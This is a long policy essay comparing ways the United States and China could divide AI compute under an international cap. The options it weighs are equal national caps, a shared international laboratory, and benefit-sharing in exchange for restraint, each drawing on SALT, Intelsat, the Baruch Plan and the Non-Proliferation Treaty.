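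President Nixon had good reason to accept the smaller number of missiles. According to FAS's *SALT 1*, the Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, while the United States had added none since 1967. Five more years at that pace would have given the Soviet Union about 2,600, roughly two and a half times the American total. The freeze appealed to Nixon because it would stop the gap from widening, and a compute freeze would appeal to China for the same reason if China expected to fall further behind.

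The agreement also did not cover most of the areas in which the United States was ahead. *SALT Treaties* mentions its bombers, its bases close to Soviet territory and its larger number of missile warheads. The agreement set no limit on MIRVs, the multiple warheads that the Americans had begun to fit to their missiles and that could each hit a different target.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, didn't think this was enough. A Baltimore Sun editorial in the Congressional Record (1972) quotes his objection that "you cannot freeze technology", meaning that the American advantages might not last as long as the Soviet numbers. He proposed an amendment asking the president to ensure that no future treaty limited American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The Nixon administration backed it, and Congress attached it to the resolution approving the agreement.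 The editorial notes that the Pentagon was meanwhile recommending "technological superiority" to make up for having fewer missiles.

Jackson's complaint resembled China's today. He didn't want his country to accept a smaller number, even temporarily, and even while the United States was ahead in most other respects. China would be accepting a much worse ratio without comparable advantages elsewhere.

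President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on equal totals at Vladivostok in November 1974. Brezhnev told Ford he would have preferred to extend the existing agreement, which allowed him more missiles, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Under the terms recorded in the State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, each country could have 2,400 launchers, counting land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, and could put MIRVs on no more than 1,320 of its missiles.

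Equal totals were easier to defend because Ford could tell Congress that he had met Jackson's demand. Each country could also choose its own mix of forces, so the Americans could keep more bombers and the Soviets more land-based missiles.

Equal limits also required only small changes to either side's forces. When the two governments declared their forces in 1979, the United States had 2,283 launchers and the Soviet Union had 2,504. A limit of 2,400 required the Soviet Union to remove about 100 and let the United States add about as many. The gap in MIRVs was wider, with 1,046 American missiles to 752 Soviet ones, but both were well under the limit of 1,320, so the Soviet Union could still catch up in a technology where the United States had led. An equal cap on compute is much harder to set because any single number will be far from the US figure of 75, the Chinese figure of 15, or both.

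The equal totals did not reflect several inequalities. Soviet land-based missiles were generally bigger, so each could carry more warheads. The United States had bases in Europe from which its aircraft could reach Soviet territory, and Britain and France had their own nuclear weapons. The Soviets had wanted to include the American bases, but Brezhnev agreed to leave them out. Negotiators of a compute cap would probably have the same argument about allied data centres. Because the totals covered launchers, both countries could keep adding warheads, much as two countries with equal numbers of chips could keep improving the software they run on them.

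Equal totals had helped the two leaders reach a deal. The two governments wrote them into the SALT II treaty of 1979, with a reduction to 2,250 launchers from 1981, as The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* shows. Senator Jackson had demanded equal totals but opposed the treaty anyway, partly because only the Soviet Union could keep very heavy missiles. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

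### Would Washington accept parity?

The obvious American objection is that an equal cap would reward the country that is behind. American companies paid for most of the world's AI chips, and China would get the same standing for nothing. In the earlier bargaining example, where each government would give up 10 percentage points to avoid a race, the United States would allow China 45% only if it expected China to get at least 35% from a race.

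Avoiding the race may be worth far more than 10 points, however. Gan's illustrative payoffs show how much depends on the danger. If each country's share of control equals its share of compute, the American payoffs are

- with parity: 0.9 × (1 + 0.45 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.32
- with a race that it leads 75 to 15: 0.6 × (1 + 0.75 × 4) − 0.8 = 1.60

The United States would do better to race than to accept equal caps if the race's chance of catastrophe were below about 22%, instead of the 40% Gan assumes. Its best outcome is a freeze at 75 to 15, which is worth 3.40. Even an American president very worried about AI would therefore probably ask for that freeze first and offer parity only if China refused.

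Scher goes further in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, arguing that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its rivals, while a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owner along with everyone else. If he is right, the United States would lose little by giving up its lead in the race to build one. Amodei thinks companies can build powerful AI safely, so he would see parity as a real sacrifice. The two disagree mainly about whether anyone could control the technology, and a fairer formula for dividing chips wouldn't settle that.

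The other common objection is that the United States would never idle its chips. This is probably right about a sudden cut from 75 units to 15. Governments have phased out profitable products before, such as the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but Scher puts that market at about $10 billion and guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times larger. The United States also scrapped warships after 1922, but those belonged to its navy. Private companies own most AI chips, and the government would have to compensate them if it took the chips.

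The MIRI draft avoids most of this cost, since companies could keep using their chips to serve customers with existing models instead of having to turn off four-fifths of their machines. They would still lose a great deal because they couldn't train the much better models that investors were hoping for when they paid for many of these chips.

Even a cut to 15 units might be possible if it were gradual. Suppose again that a fifth of the original chips fail each year. If Chinese companies replaced theirs and American companies replaced none, the United States would fall from 75 units to China's 15 in four years without turning off a working chip. American customers would have to manage with less compute each year, and China would have to accept being behind for most of the four years.

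Raising China to the American level would spare American companies this, but Washington would have to let China have another 60 units. Many officials who would refuse to idle American chips would also refuse to sell that many to China.

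## One shared international project

Equal national caps would leave the United States and China with separate AI industries of the same permitted size. Under a shared international project, companies and governments everywhere would have to stay below a cap, and a single jointly run body would do any work above it. China would give up its chance of overtaking the United States, and in return it would own part of whatever the joint body built. The American lead at the time of signing would then matter less, provided that China's share was large enough and nobody could take it away.

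### Proposals for a joint laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a laboratory that would be the only one in the world legally allowed to train models above the cap. The suggested cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure MIRI later chose for its own draft. Governments that signed would make cloud companies block larger runs and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out. The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to rebuild them in a form it could prove safe, and move on to stronger ones only if that worked. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as successors to AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The paper sets aside the question of whether governments would agree to any of this and gives no voting rules.

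*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, also pairs MAGIC with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. But Miotti's (2023) draft treaty for the cap, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, has no exemption for a joint laboratory. Members would negotiate to create an agency that would inspect data centres, study how to control very powerful AI and adjust the cap. The agency could lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. It would probably have to train models above the cap to gather that evidence, which the treaty doesn't clearly permit. A Chinese negotiator also wouldn't know who would control the agency and therefore decide when the cap ended.

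ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti founded, returned to the idea in 2024 with *A Narrow Path*. The plan would first use national laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions to keep the ban from collapsing. The second phase includes a joint research project called GUARD. The last phase would work on the science needed for powerful AI under human control.

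The 2026 proposal *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* would pool chips as well as research. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would move most of the world's frontier compute, including the chips that run finished models, into a few monitored sites. Members would get some of it back for approved uses once the situation was stable. The organisation would have a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community.

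That community, which began work in 1952, is a fairly encouraging precedent for a country under restrictions. After the war, the Allies capped West German steel output, and an international authority controlled how much Ruhr coal was exported. France then proposed putting both countries' coal and steel under one executive, on which each would have two of the nine members. West Germany joined partly because the Allies agreed to end the special limits on its industry. China might welcome a joint AI body that replaced the export controls in the same way, but not one added to them. But West Germany was still occupied and relied on American protection, so it had fewer alternatives than China has.

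The most detailed design is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the body that ran the first global satellite network. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially any economically useful task more cheaply than people.) The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Forethought assumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

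| | MAGIC | Multi-sovereign organisation | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Not specified | Strong executive, but about 30% of members can shut down data centres | 52% for the United States |
| Data centres | A neutral site, such as Singapore | A few remote sites, starting with existing ones | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| Staff | Chosen for expertise, security and national balance | Not specified | Employees of companies under contract |
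| Trained models | Kept inside the laboratory | Held by the organisation | Encrypted, with a part for each founding country |
| Results | Shared among all signatories | Approved uses, with compute quotas reflecting population and need | Profits in proportion to investment |

Some proposals for shared projects deliberately exclude China. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States and its allies, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes one among middle-sized "bridge powers". Such projects might pool money and talent well, but they wouldn't give China a reason to accept a cap. China was never a partner in the International Space Station, and in 2011 Congress barred NASA from working directly with China, which finished its own station in 2022. Countries could also share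 control without sharing a laboratory. Under Daniel Kokotajlo's Plan A, described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check.

### Votes by contribution

The obvious way to divide votes is by what each country contributes. If votes were proportional to compute in the running example, the United States would have 75 votes, China 15 and everyone else 10. The United States could pass anything alone, even if decisions needed a three-quarters majority. To block decisions that needed a two-thirds majority, China would need more than a third of the votes, so it would have to contribute more than 42.5 units of compute, nearly three times what it has.

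Forethought's design has much the same result. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the last 23% would be for sale. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Together the founders would have 67%, so they could take any major decision without anyone else's votes, and China couldn't block it even if it bought every share for sale. Forethought openly says that one reason for the United States to join is that the plan would let it "entrench its dominance in AI".

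The real Intelsat's history is somewhat better for China. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States had 60.1% of the votes under the interim agreements of 1964. Votes followed expected use of the system, estimated from long-distance telephone traffic, and counting calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share. That share could not fall below 50.5%, no matter how many countries joined. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed votes worth 12.5% from other members, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the Europeans couldn't block such a decision permanently, but the United States still needed some support from its allies. The agreements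 also required members to negotiate permanent terms later. Those terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, also lost that role.

So a leader has agreed to give up a dominant position before and kept its word. The United States did this because it cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and expected its technical lead to shrink anyway. In AI, the early choices may decide everything that follows. Forethought's draft treaty sets the deadline for permanent terms at 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first. China might therefore get a fairer share of the votes only after the most important decisions had been made.

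The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat in its early years. American officials had kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because they feared Soviet delays and partly because smaller countries would have wanted each country to have one vote. The Soviet Union launched a rival network in 1971 that stayed tiny, but a Chinese rival to a joint AI project probably wouldn't stay that small.

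Votes allotted by contribution can also lag far behind the contributions. China produces about 17% of the world's output but has only about 6% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund. The United States has about 16.5%, enough to block the largest decisions, which need 85%. In 2010 the members agreed to move some votes to China and other growing economies, but Congress took five years to approve the change. Chinese officials would surely remember this if they were told that their country's votes in an AI project would grow with its chip industry.

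### Votes by parity

The United States and China already share one large scientific project on equal terms: ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France. It has seven members. The European Union, as host, pays about 45% of the cost, while the United States, China and four other countries contribute about 9% each, mostly by supplying parts. All seven have a right to the resulting technology. But the project is many years late. Also, neither country had a big lead in fusion to lose, and no one expected the reactor to give its owner power over the others.

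Parity in a joint AI project would let Washington and Beijing each block the other, but a stalemate would hurt China more. The national caps would still apply even if the joint laboratory never agreed on anything. If those caps limited only training runs, the United States would keep its extra chips and its best existing models, and China would remain in the inferior position it had joined the project to escape. American negotiators could therefore threaten to walk out with less to lose than Chinese ones. The treaty could reduce that advantage by raising China's national allowance whenever the project stalled.

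The multi-sovereign proposal handles deadlock by making it easier to stop work than to start it. Roughly 30% of the members could pause AI progress or switch off a data centre, though the exact threshold is undecided. In an organisation of 100 countries, neither the United States nor China could do either alone, but each could probably find 29 allies. That would reassure a country that mainly feared its rival would seize the project.

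The same proposal would eventually distribute compute with more regard for population and need. China has about 17% of the world's people and the United States about 4%, so if population alone decided, China would get 17 of the world's 100 units, only slightly more than the 15 it has now, and the United States would get 4. China would gain relative to the United States almost entirely because the United States would lose compute, which gives Washington little reason to sign.

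### Buildings, people and models

Votes matter less if one government can send soldiers into the data centre. MAGIC would therefore be based in a neutral country, and Hausenloy and his colleagues suggest Singapore because it gets on well with both the US and China. But Singapore might not have enough electricity. A project with as much compute as China has now would need almost four gigawatts, more than half of Singapore's consumption, if its chips used as much electricity as those in Colossus. Newer chips need less electricity for the same work, but a project of that size would probably still have to go somewhere bigger or be split between several countries.

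The multi-sovereign organisation would start with existing data centres, and most large ones are in the United States. Forethought would put half the compute there and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches to stop the United States from taking over its half. China would have neither a data centre nor a switch unless the founders changed the terms for it.

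A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own chips. Forethought would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. A version for the United States and China could require keys from both countries. But the project would have to unlock the weights inside a data centre to use them, and the host government could then try to copy them. Forethought proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible".

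MAGIC would choose researchers for their expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and try to balance nationalities. If an American security service ran the checks, it could keep out most Chinese applicants without anyone changing the rules. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do the work. China would then be paying an American company to build AI that Chinese engineers might never see.

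Even equal access to the finished models could leave China behind. If both countries could run the joint project's AI as much as they liked on their own chips, the United States could run five times as many copies. The project would therefore have to share computing power as well as models, or limit each country to the same total computing power.

### The Baruch Plan

These arrangements describe how the project would work once it exists. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* criticizes proposals for an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, or of Intelsat for being made "without much discussion of how we get to those institutions". How to reach such an arrangement was the hardest question in 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority.

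The idea came from a report that a panel chaired by David Lilienthal wrote for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson. Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's leading scientist. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could do only safer work, such as medical research. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that any government thinking of seizing those on its soil would know that its rivals could do the same. This way of siting plants would also suit data centres.

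Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added a demand that no country be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. Acheson thought this pointless, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

The order of steps mattered more. The authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium, so foreign inspectors would enter the Soviet Union early. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining knowledge only after the whole system of control was working. At the time, the United States had about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none. In July, while the delegates were still arguing in New York, the American military exploded two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

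To Moscow, this looked like a way to preserve the American monopoly. If the plan broke down halfway, the United States would still have its bombs and would know where the Soviet mines were, while the Soviet Union would have lost years of work. If the plan succeeded, American engineers would still know how to build a bomb, and an authority with a majority friendly to the United States would decide where the Soviet Union could have reactors. The United States would also largely decide for itself when controls were good enough for it to disarm.

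Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order on 19 June. He proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons at once and require countries to destroy their stocks within three months. Governments would work out inspections separately, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto in the Security Council. Each government proposed the order that would leave it better off if the other cheated. The Americans refused Gromyko's proposal because they would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

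At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was useless without Soviet consent, and the Security Council never put the plan into effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

A better sequence might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and he had little intention of stopping it. The first Soviet reactor started up days before the vote. President Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm. But the American terms gave Stalin a respectable reason to refuse, so nobody found out whether he would have accepted fairer ones.

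A joint AI project could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose Chinese companies had to declare their data centres and stop large training runs when the deal was signed, while American companies carried on until the laboratory was ready. If the laboratory took three years to open, the United States would have three more years of progress and a list of China's data centres. Both countries could instead stop on the same day and hand over chips in matching batches. This is easier with compute than it was with nine bombs, because a country can give up a few thousand chips at a time and inspectors can count them. Methods for training AI are harder to trade this way, since a country can't take them back if the deal collapses.

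### Would a joint project be any safer?

Many supporters of a cap oppose exempting anyone from it. If it were safe to train a model somewhat above the cap, countries would want to do it themselves. If it weren't, an international project would be no safer than a national one, because shared ownership wouldn't make an AI that escaped human control less dangerous. An exemption might also make the cap harder to defend, because people are less likely to accept a ban that exempts someone else than one that applies to everyone.

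Supporters reply that much of the danger comes from competition. A laboratory without rivals can stop when a test goes wrong, and Hausenloy and his colleagues would require it to stop if it couldn't prove its models were safe. Forethought thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. A mutual veto would also help, because the more worried government could block the next training run.

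This is a good argument for one project over two racing ones, but a weaker argument for one project over none. Hausenloy and his colleagues admit there is little evidence yet for the safer kinds of AI they hope to build. Forethought wants its project to fund training runs three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen, to stay well ahead of any competitor, even though this would make AGI arrive sooner.

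In Gan's illustrative example, equal caps were worth 2.32 to the United States, assuming a 10% chance of catastrophe. If a joint project with the same shares and costs raised that chance to 20%, it would be worth 2.04. It would then have to produce enough medicine, wealth or knowledge about safety to match equal caps. Even without those benefits, it would still be better for the United States than racing, which was worth 1.60.

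### Would it give away American secrets?

Americans also object that the follower would learn much more from a joint laboratory than the leader would. Chinese researchers would work beside people from OpenAI and Anthropic, and could take home what they learned if the project failed. Chinese law also requires citizens to help the country's intelligence services. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* commented that it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could rule the project out.

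The loss may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind in their methods. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, developers six months behind need about 1.7 times as much compute. With American methods, China's 15 units would do the work of 26, and the American advantage would fall from five to one to about three to one. That is a real loss, but the United States would still be well ahead if the project broke up soon after it began. The estimate covers only what American companies know at the start. The joint laboratory might later discover something much more valuable, which both countries would then have.

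Secrecy has also failed when rivals had no joint project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was largely a copy. Chinese companies already learn a lot from American models through distillation.

MAGIC would guard against leaks by dividing researchers into separate groups, monitoring their private lives and barring them from similar work after they left. Hausenloy and his colleagues would let many countries join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Forethought suggests full technical access for a small founding group and less for the rest. Washington would accept such a project much more readily if China were in the outer group, but China would then have stopped its own research in exchange for a promise that Americans would share the results.

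## Benefit-sharing in return for restraint

Under a benefit-sharing agreement, a country that accepts limits on its own AI receives models, compute or income that others produce, without having to share a laboratory with them. This might compensate China for having fewer chips than the United States, and Washington would give up less than it would under parity. But most designers of such schemes had much poorer countries than China in mind, and a promise of benefits is worth little if the giver can break it without serious consequences.

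### What a country could receive

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides the benefits that could be shared into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. It helps negotiators to divide the resources further, because a supplier can cut off access to rented chips overnight but can't take back the knowledge of how to make them.

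| Form | What the recipient gains | What it costs the giver | How easily the giver can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to frontier models | Use of systems it didn't pay to train | Computing time, and a risk of copying and misuse | In a day for online access, never for downloaded models |
| Guaranteed compute | Power to train or run models of its own | Scarce chips that its own companies want | At once for rented chips, slowly for chips the recipient holds |
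| Technology transfer | The ability to make chips or models itself | Part of its lead, permanently | Hardly at all, apart from servicing and spare parts |
| A share of income | Money to spend on anything | Profits or tax revenue | At the next payment date |

Online access is the easiest benefit to offer, because the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can watch for misuse. In January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China from their main services, so readmitting China would be a visible concession. The alternative is to hand over the model's weights, but then nobody could take the model back or stop the recipient from removing its safeguards.

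Guaranteeing China compute would change the balance more. If the United States set aside 10 of its 75 units for Chinese users, it would have 65 left and China could use 25, so the ratio would fall from 5:1 to 2.6:1. If those 10 units stayed in American data centres, Washington could restore the old ratio within hours by cutting off access. It could also let Chinese users run existing models but not train new ones, which would help Chinese hospitals more than Chinese AI developers.

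Dennis and colleagues warn that one resource may do little good without the others, since chips are no use to a country without engineers or reliable electricity. China has the engineers, data and power stations, and mainly lacks the chips. Chipmaking technology would therefore help China far more than it would help most countries, and sharing it with China would reduce the US lead far more.

Money is the most flexible benefit, but governments and companies have a poor record of keeping promises to share it. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but only five of 31 exceeded that in 2023. A 2019 proposal called the Windfall Clause would have AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any enormous future profits. OpenAI began with a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns and directed the excess to a non-profit. It dropped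 the cap in 2025 to attract more investment.

### Who the proposals are for

Many international agreements include a payment of this kind. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of the Nagoya Protocol, which it describes as, crudely, a payment for genetic resources. Countries rich in plants and animals let others use these resources in return for a share of the gains. In a compute agreement, a country would be paid for restraint, so the payment should depend on how much AI it could otherwise have built.

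Miotti's draft treaty has one sentence on sharing benefits, which commits members to work together in good faith on measures to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world. It doesn't say who would pay, how much or by when, so a Chinese negotiator couldn't name anything it would deliver. If China joined, it would be obliged to share as much as the United States. The treaty's low cap on training also means that the benefits would have to come from fairly weak systems.

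Dennis and colleagues write mainly about low- and middle-income countries, which they define as those with an average income of $14,005 or less in 2023. China was just below that line, but they class it with the United States as a leading AI power, so their report treats it mostly as a country that would share benefits. They discuss sharing as a way to make an AI race less intense, as well as to support economic growth and national control over technology. A country that expects part of the winner's gains has less to fear from losing, so it may take fewer risks to win. They also cite models in which some kinds of sharing have the opposite effect, because technology that narrows the gap can lead a follower to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

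Dennis and colleagues directly discuss a rival like China in only one short passage. They suggest that if the United States became extremely dominant in AI, it might offer competitors limited and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They add that this would be politically harder than sharing with other countries and would pose a greater security problem.

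*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modelled on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech promoting the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and keep chips and dangerous models away from countries outside the agreement. Recipients could choose among cheap access to models, help in adapting them, chips to run them on, training and cash. These benefits would compensate members for regulating, and the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them. O'Keefe thinks the threat of exclusion would be effective because the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

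O'Keefe intends these benefits mainly for the global South, partly so that the United States can compete with China's offers of technology. He leaves open whether China could join, but admits that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the scheme unless China were included. Beijing's best way to get an invitation would therefore be to build that industry first, but by then it would need the benefits much less.

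Other proposals also address countries behind the frontier. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would obtain or build AI for people commercial developers neglect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats shared technology as a way to attract countries that are not at the forefront.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds an AI that can do almost all remote work, the United States has about 80% of the world's chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments agree that the United States will slow down and let China verify that it has. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or some of the income from American growth. The older models could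 be of little use to China, because Chinese developers are now only about six months behind. A year-old American model would be no better than their own unless the gap had widened.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a staged plan in which countries would pool resources before agreeing on binding limits, so that they could benefit from AI without paying for fully independent programmes. That saving makes sense for most of the world, but China has spent years and a great deal of money trying to make its programme independent.

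### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the biggest test so far of exchanging benefits for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits members to help one another develop it (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

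Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a lecture series, traces these promises to the belief that even a small nuclear arsenal could deter any enemy. On that view, a country that renounced one gave up something valuable and could expect something in return. The treaty also let members leave if they felt threatened.

Suppliers largely kept Article IV's promise for ordinary reactors. Countries such as Japan and South Korea built large nuclear industries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs projects in medicine and farming as well as energy. Suppliers were much less willing to share enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for a bomb. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the main exporters formed a group in response to restrict such sales. South Korea has more than two dozen reactors, but for decades its agreement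 with Washington kept it from enriching uranium without American consent. In 2008 the exporters' group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade even though India had never signed the treaty, so countries that had signed had reason to question what they had gained by it.

Article VI is harder to judge. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. By January 2025 it had 12,241, according to Swedish research cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The total has fallen by more than 80% from its peak, but much of that fall followed agreements that Washington and Moscow made around the end of the Cold War and might well have made without Article VI. The last of these agreements, New START, expired in February 2026, and some countries are now adding to their arsenals.

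Critics complain that the treaty's 1967 cut-off created two permanent classes of country, since no other country can join the recognised nuclear powers, however long it complies. *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, a legal reference entry, notes that the treaty's inspections apply only to countries without nuclear weapons. Dennis and colleagues think this inequality has caused growing resentment. China joined as a recognised nuclear power, so it has never been on the weaker side of the bargain.

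States without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to improve the terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, when its original 25-year term ended. The members extended it indefinitely in return for commitments that included a ban on nuclear tests and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban has still not come into force, and no weapons-free zone exists in the Middle East. A country that accepts a compute cap in exchange for benefits would do better to keep an expiry date, so that the country providing the benefits has to earn each renewal.

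In May 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. The president of the conference had warned that the treaty might lose its credibility if this happened again. Sources differ on how far the treaty's unequal bargain was to blame. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the breakdown to disagreement over disarmament. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons was a very important reason for the failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that a single regional dispute caused all three failures. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still finds divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses.

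Almost every country remains in the treaty all the same, so an unequal bargain can last a long time. But most members had never come close to building a bomb and gave up little by signing. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence of whether benefits could persuade a country to stop a programme nearly as good as the leader's.

### Why a near-peer would want more

Ethiopia has no prospect of training a frontier model, so it would gain from almost any benefit offered in return for restraint. China would be giving up a real chance to lead, and the same benefits would matter much less to it. In early 2025, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription would have cost at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries, but less than 2% in China.

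Even very large payments might not be enough. Giving China 0.7% of US national income, the UN's target for all of a country's foreign aid, would cost about $210 billion a year, more than Ethiopia's entire economy produces, and Congress would have to vote for it. The money would add about 1% to China's national income, less than a quarter of what the Chinese economy normally gains in a year.

Gan's illustrative payoffs give another way to estimate how much the United States would have to offer. For Chinese leaders who think racing and pausing are equally dangerous, a race to 40% of the world's compute is worth 1.54 and a freeze at 15% is worth 1.24. The gap is 0.30, but China would need benefits worth 0.33 because it has only a 90% chance of surviving to enjoy them. Survival counts as 1, so the United States would have to offer something a third as valuable as China's survival. Letting China's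 share of compute rise from 15% to about 23% would have the same effect. This result partly follows from Gan's assumption that control is very valuable. But if Chinese leaders care even half that much about control, a little more compute may be easier to offer than an enormous amount of money.

Benefit-sharing would also leave China dependent on the United States. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country could come to rely on foreign AI for its economy and public services, and the provider could then threaten to cut it off. The threat would grow over time. If Chinese companies stopped training frontier models, they could probably start again after a year, but after ten years their engineers would have moved to other work and their methods would be out of date.

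Dennis and colleagues also worry that a leading country could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for a deal that preserved its lead. They had poorer countries in mind, but Beijing already sees US export controls in much the same way. China has more protection than a poorer country such as Ethiopia would, because it could respond to a broken promise by restricting rare earth exports.

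Military uses are the hardest to share. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers protect a power grid or help an enemy shut it down, and no American president would knowingly give China's army a tool for such an attack. Dennis and colleagues consider sharing systems without their most sensitive capabilities, but think this would be difficult and might leave little worth having. China's army would also have reasons to refuse online access. If it planned operations on an American company's servers, the company might read the plans and could end the service in a war.

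The United States could give China some defensive help, such as warnings about software flaws. It already gives China data on objects in orbit so that satellites don't collide. But better defences wouldn't stop the American military from using five times as much compute. To deal with that, China would need a limit on American military AI or more compute of its own.

### Making withdrawal expensive

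American policy on access to AI can change quickly. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted every country into one of three groups, which determined its access to chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Biden administration published the rule in January 2025, and by early May the Trump administration was planning to repeal it. A Chinese government that gave up part of its AI programme would want benefits that could survive an American election.

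Putting the hardware in China would help. Suppose the 10 units of compute from the earlier example were in Chinese data centres under Chinese control, and a fifth of the original stock failed each year. If Washington stopped sending replacements, China would still have 6 units after two years and none after five. That might give China enough time to rebuild its own programme.

But those chips would also keep working if China broke the agreement. O'Keefe warns that a recipient could leave with the compute and model weights it had received, so he wants benefits that help recipients without rewarding defectors. It is hard to achieve both. Delivering the chips in small batches would limit the damage either side could do, but it would also leave China with less if the deliveries stopped.

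Placing chips in a country doesn't necessarily give it control over them. CNAS supports building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the United States in compute. A small ally might accept that condition, since it wasn't going to overtake the United States anyway. China would see it as the same permanent inferiority it objects to in a cap. Chips might eventually have built-in locks that let them run models but not train them. Dennis and colleagues say such mechanisms need much more research, and China would suspect that Washington could use the same locks to turn the chips off.

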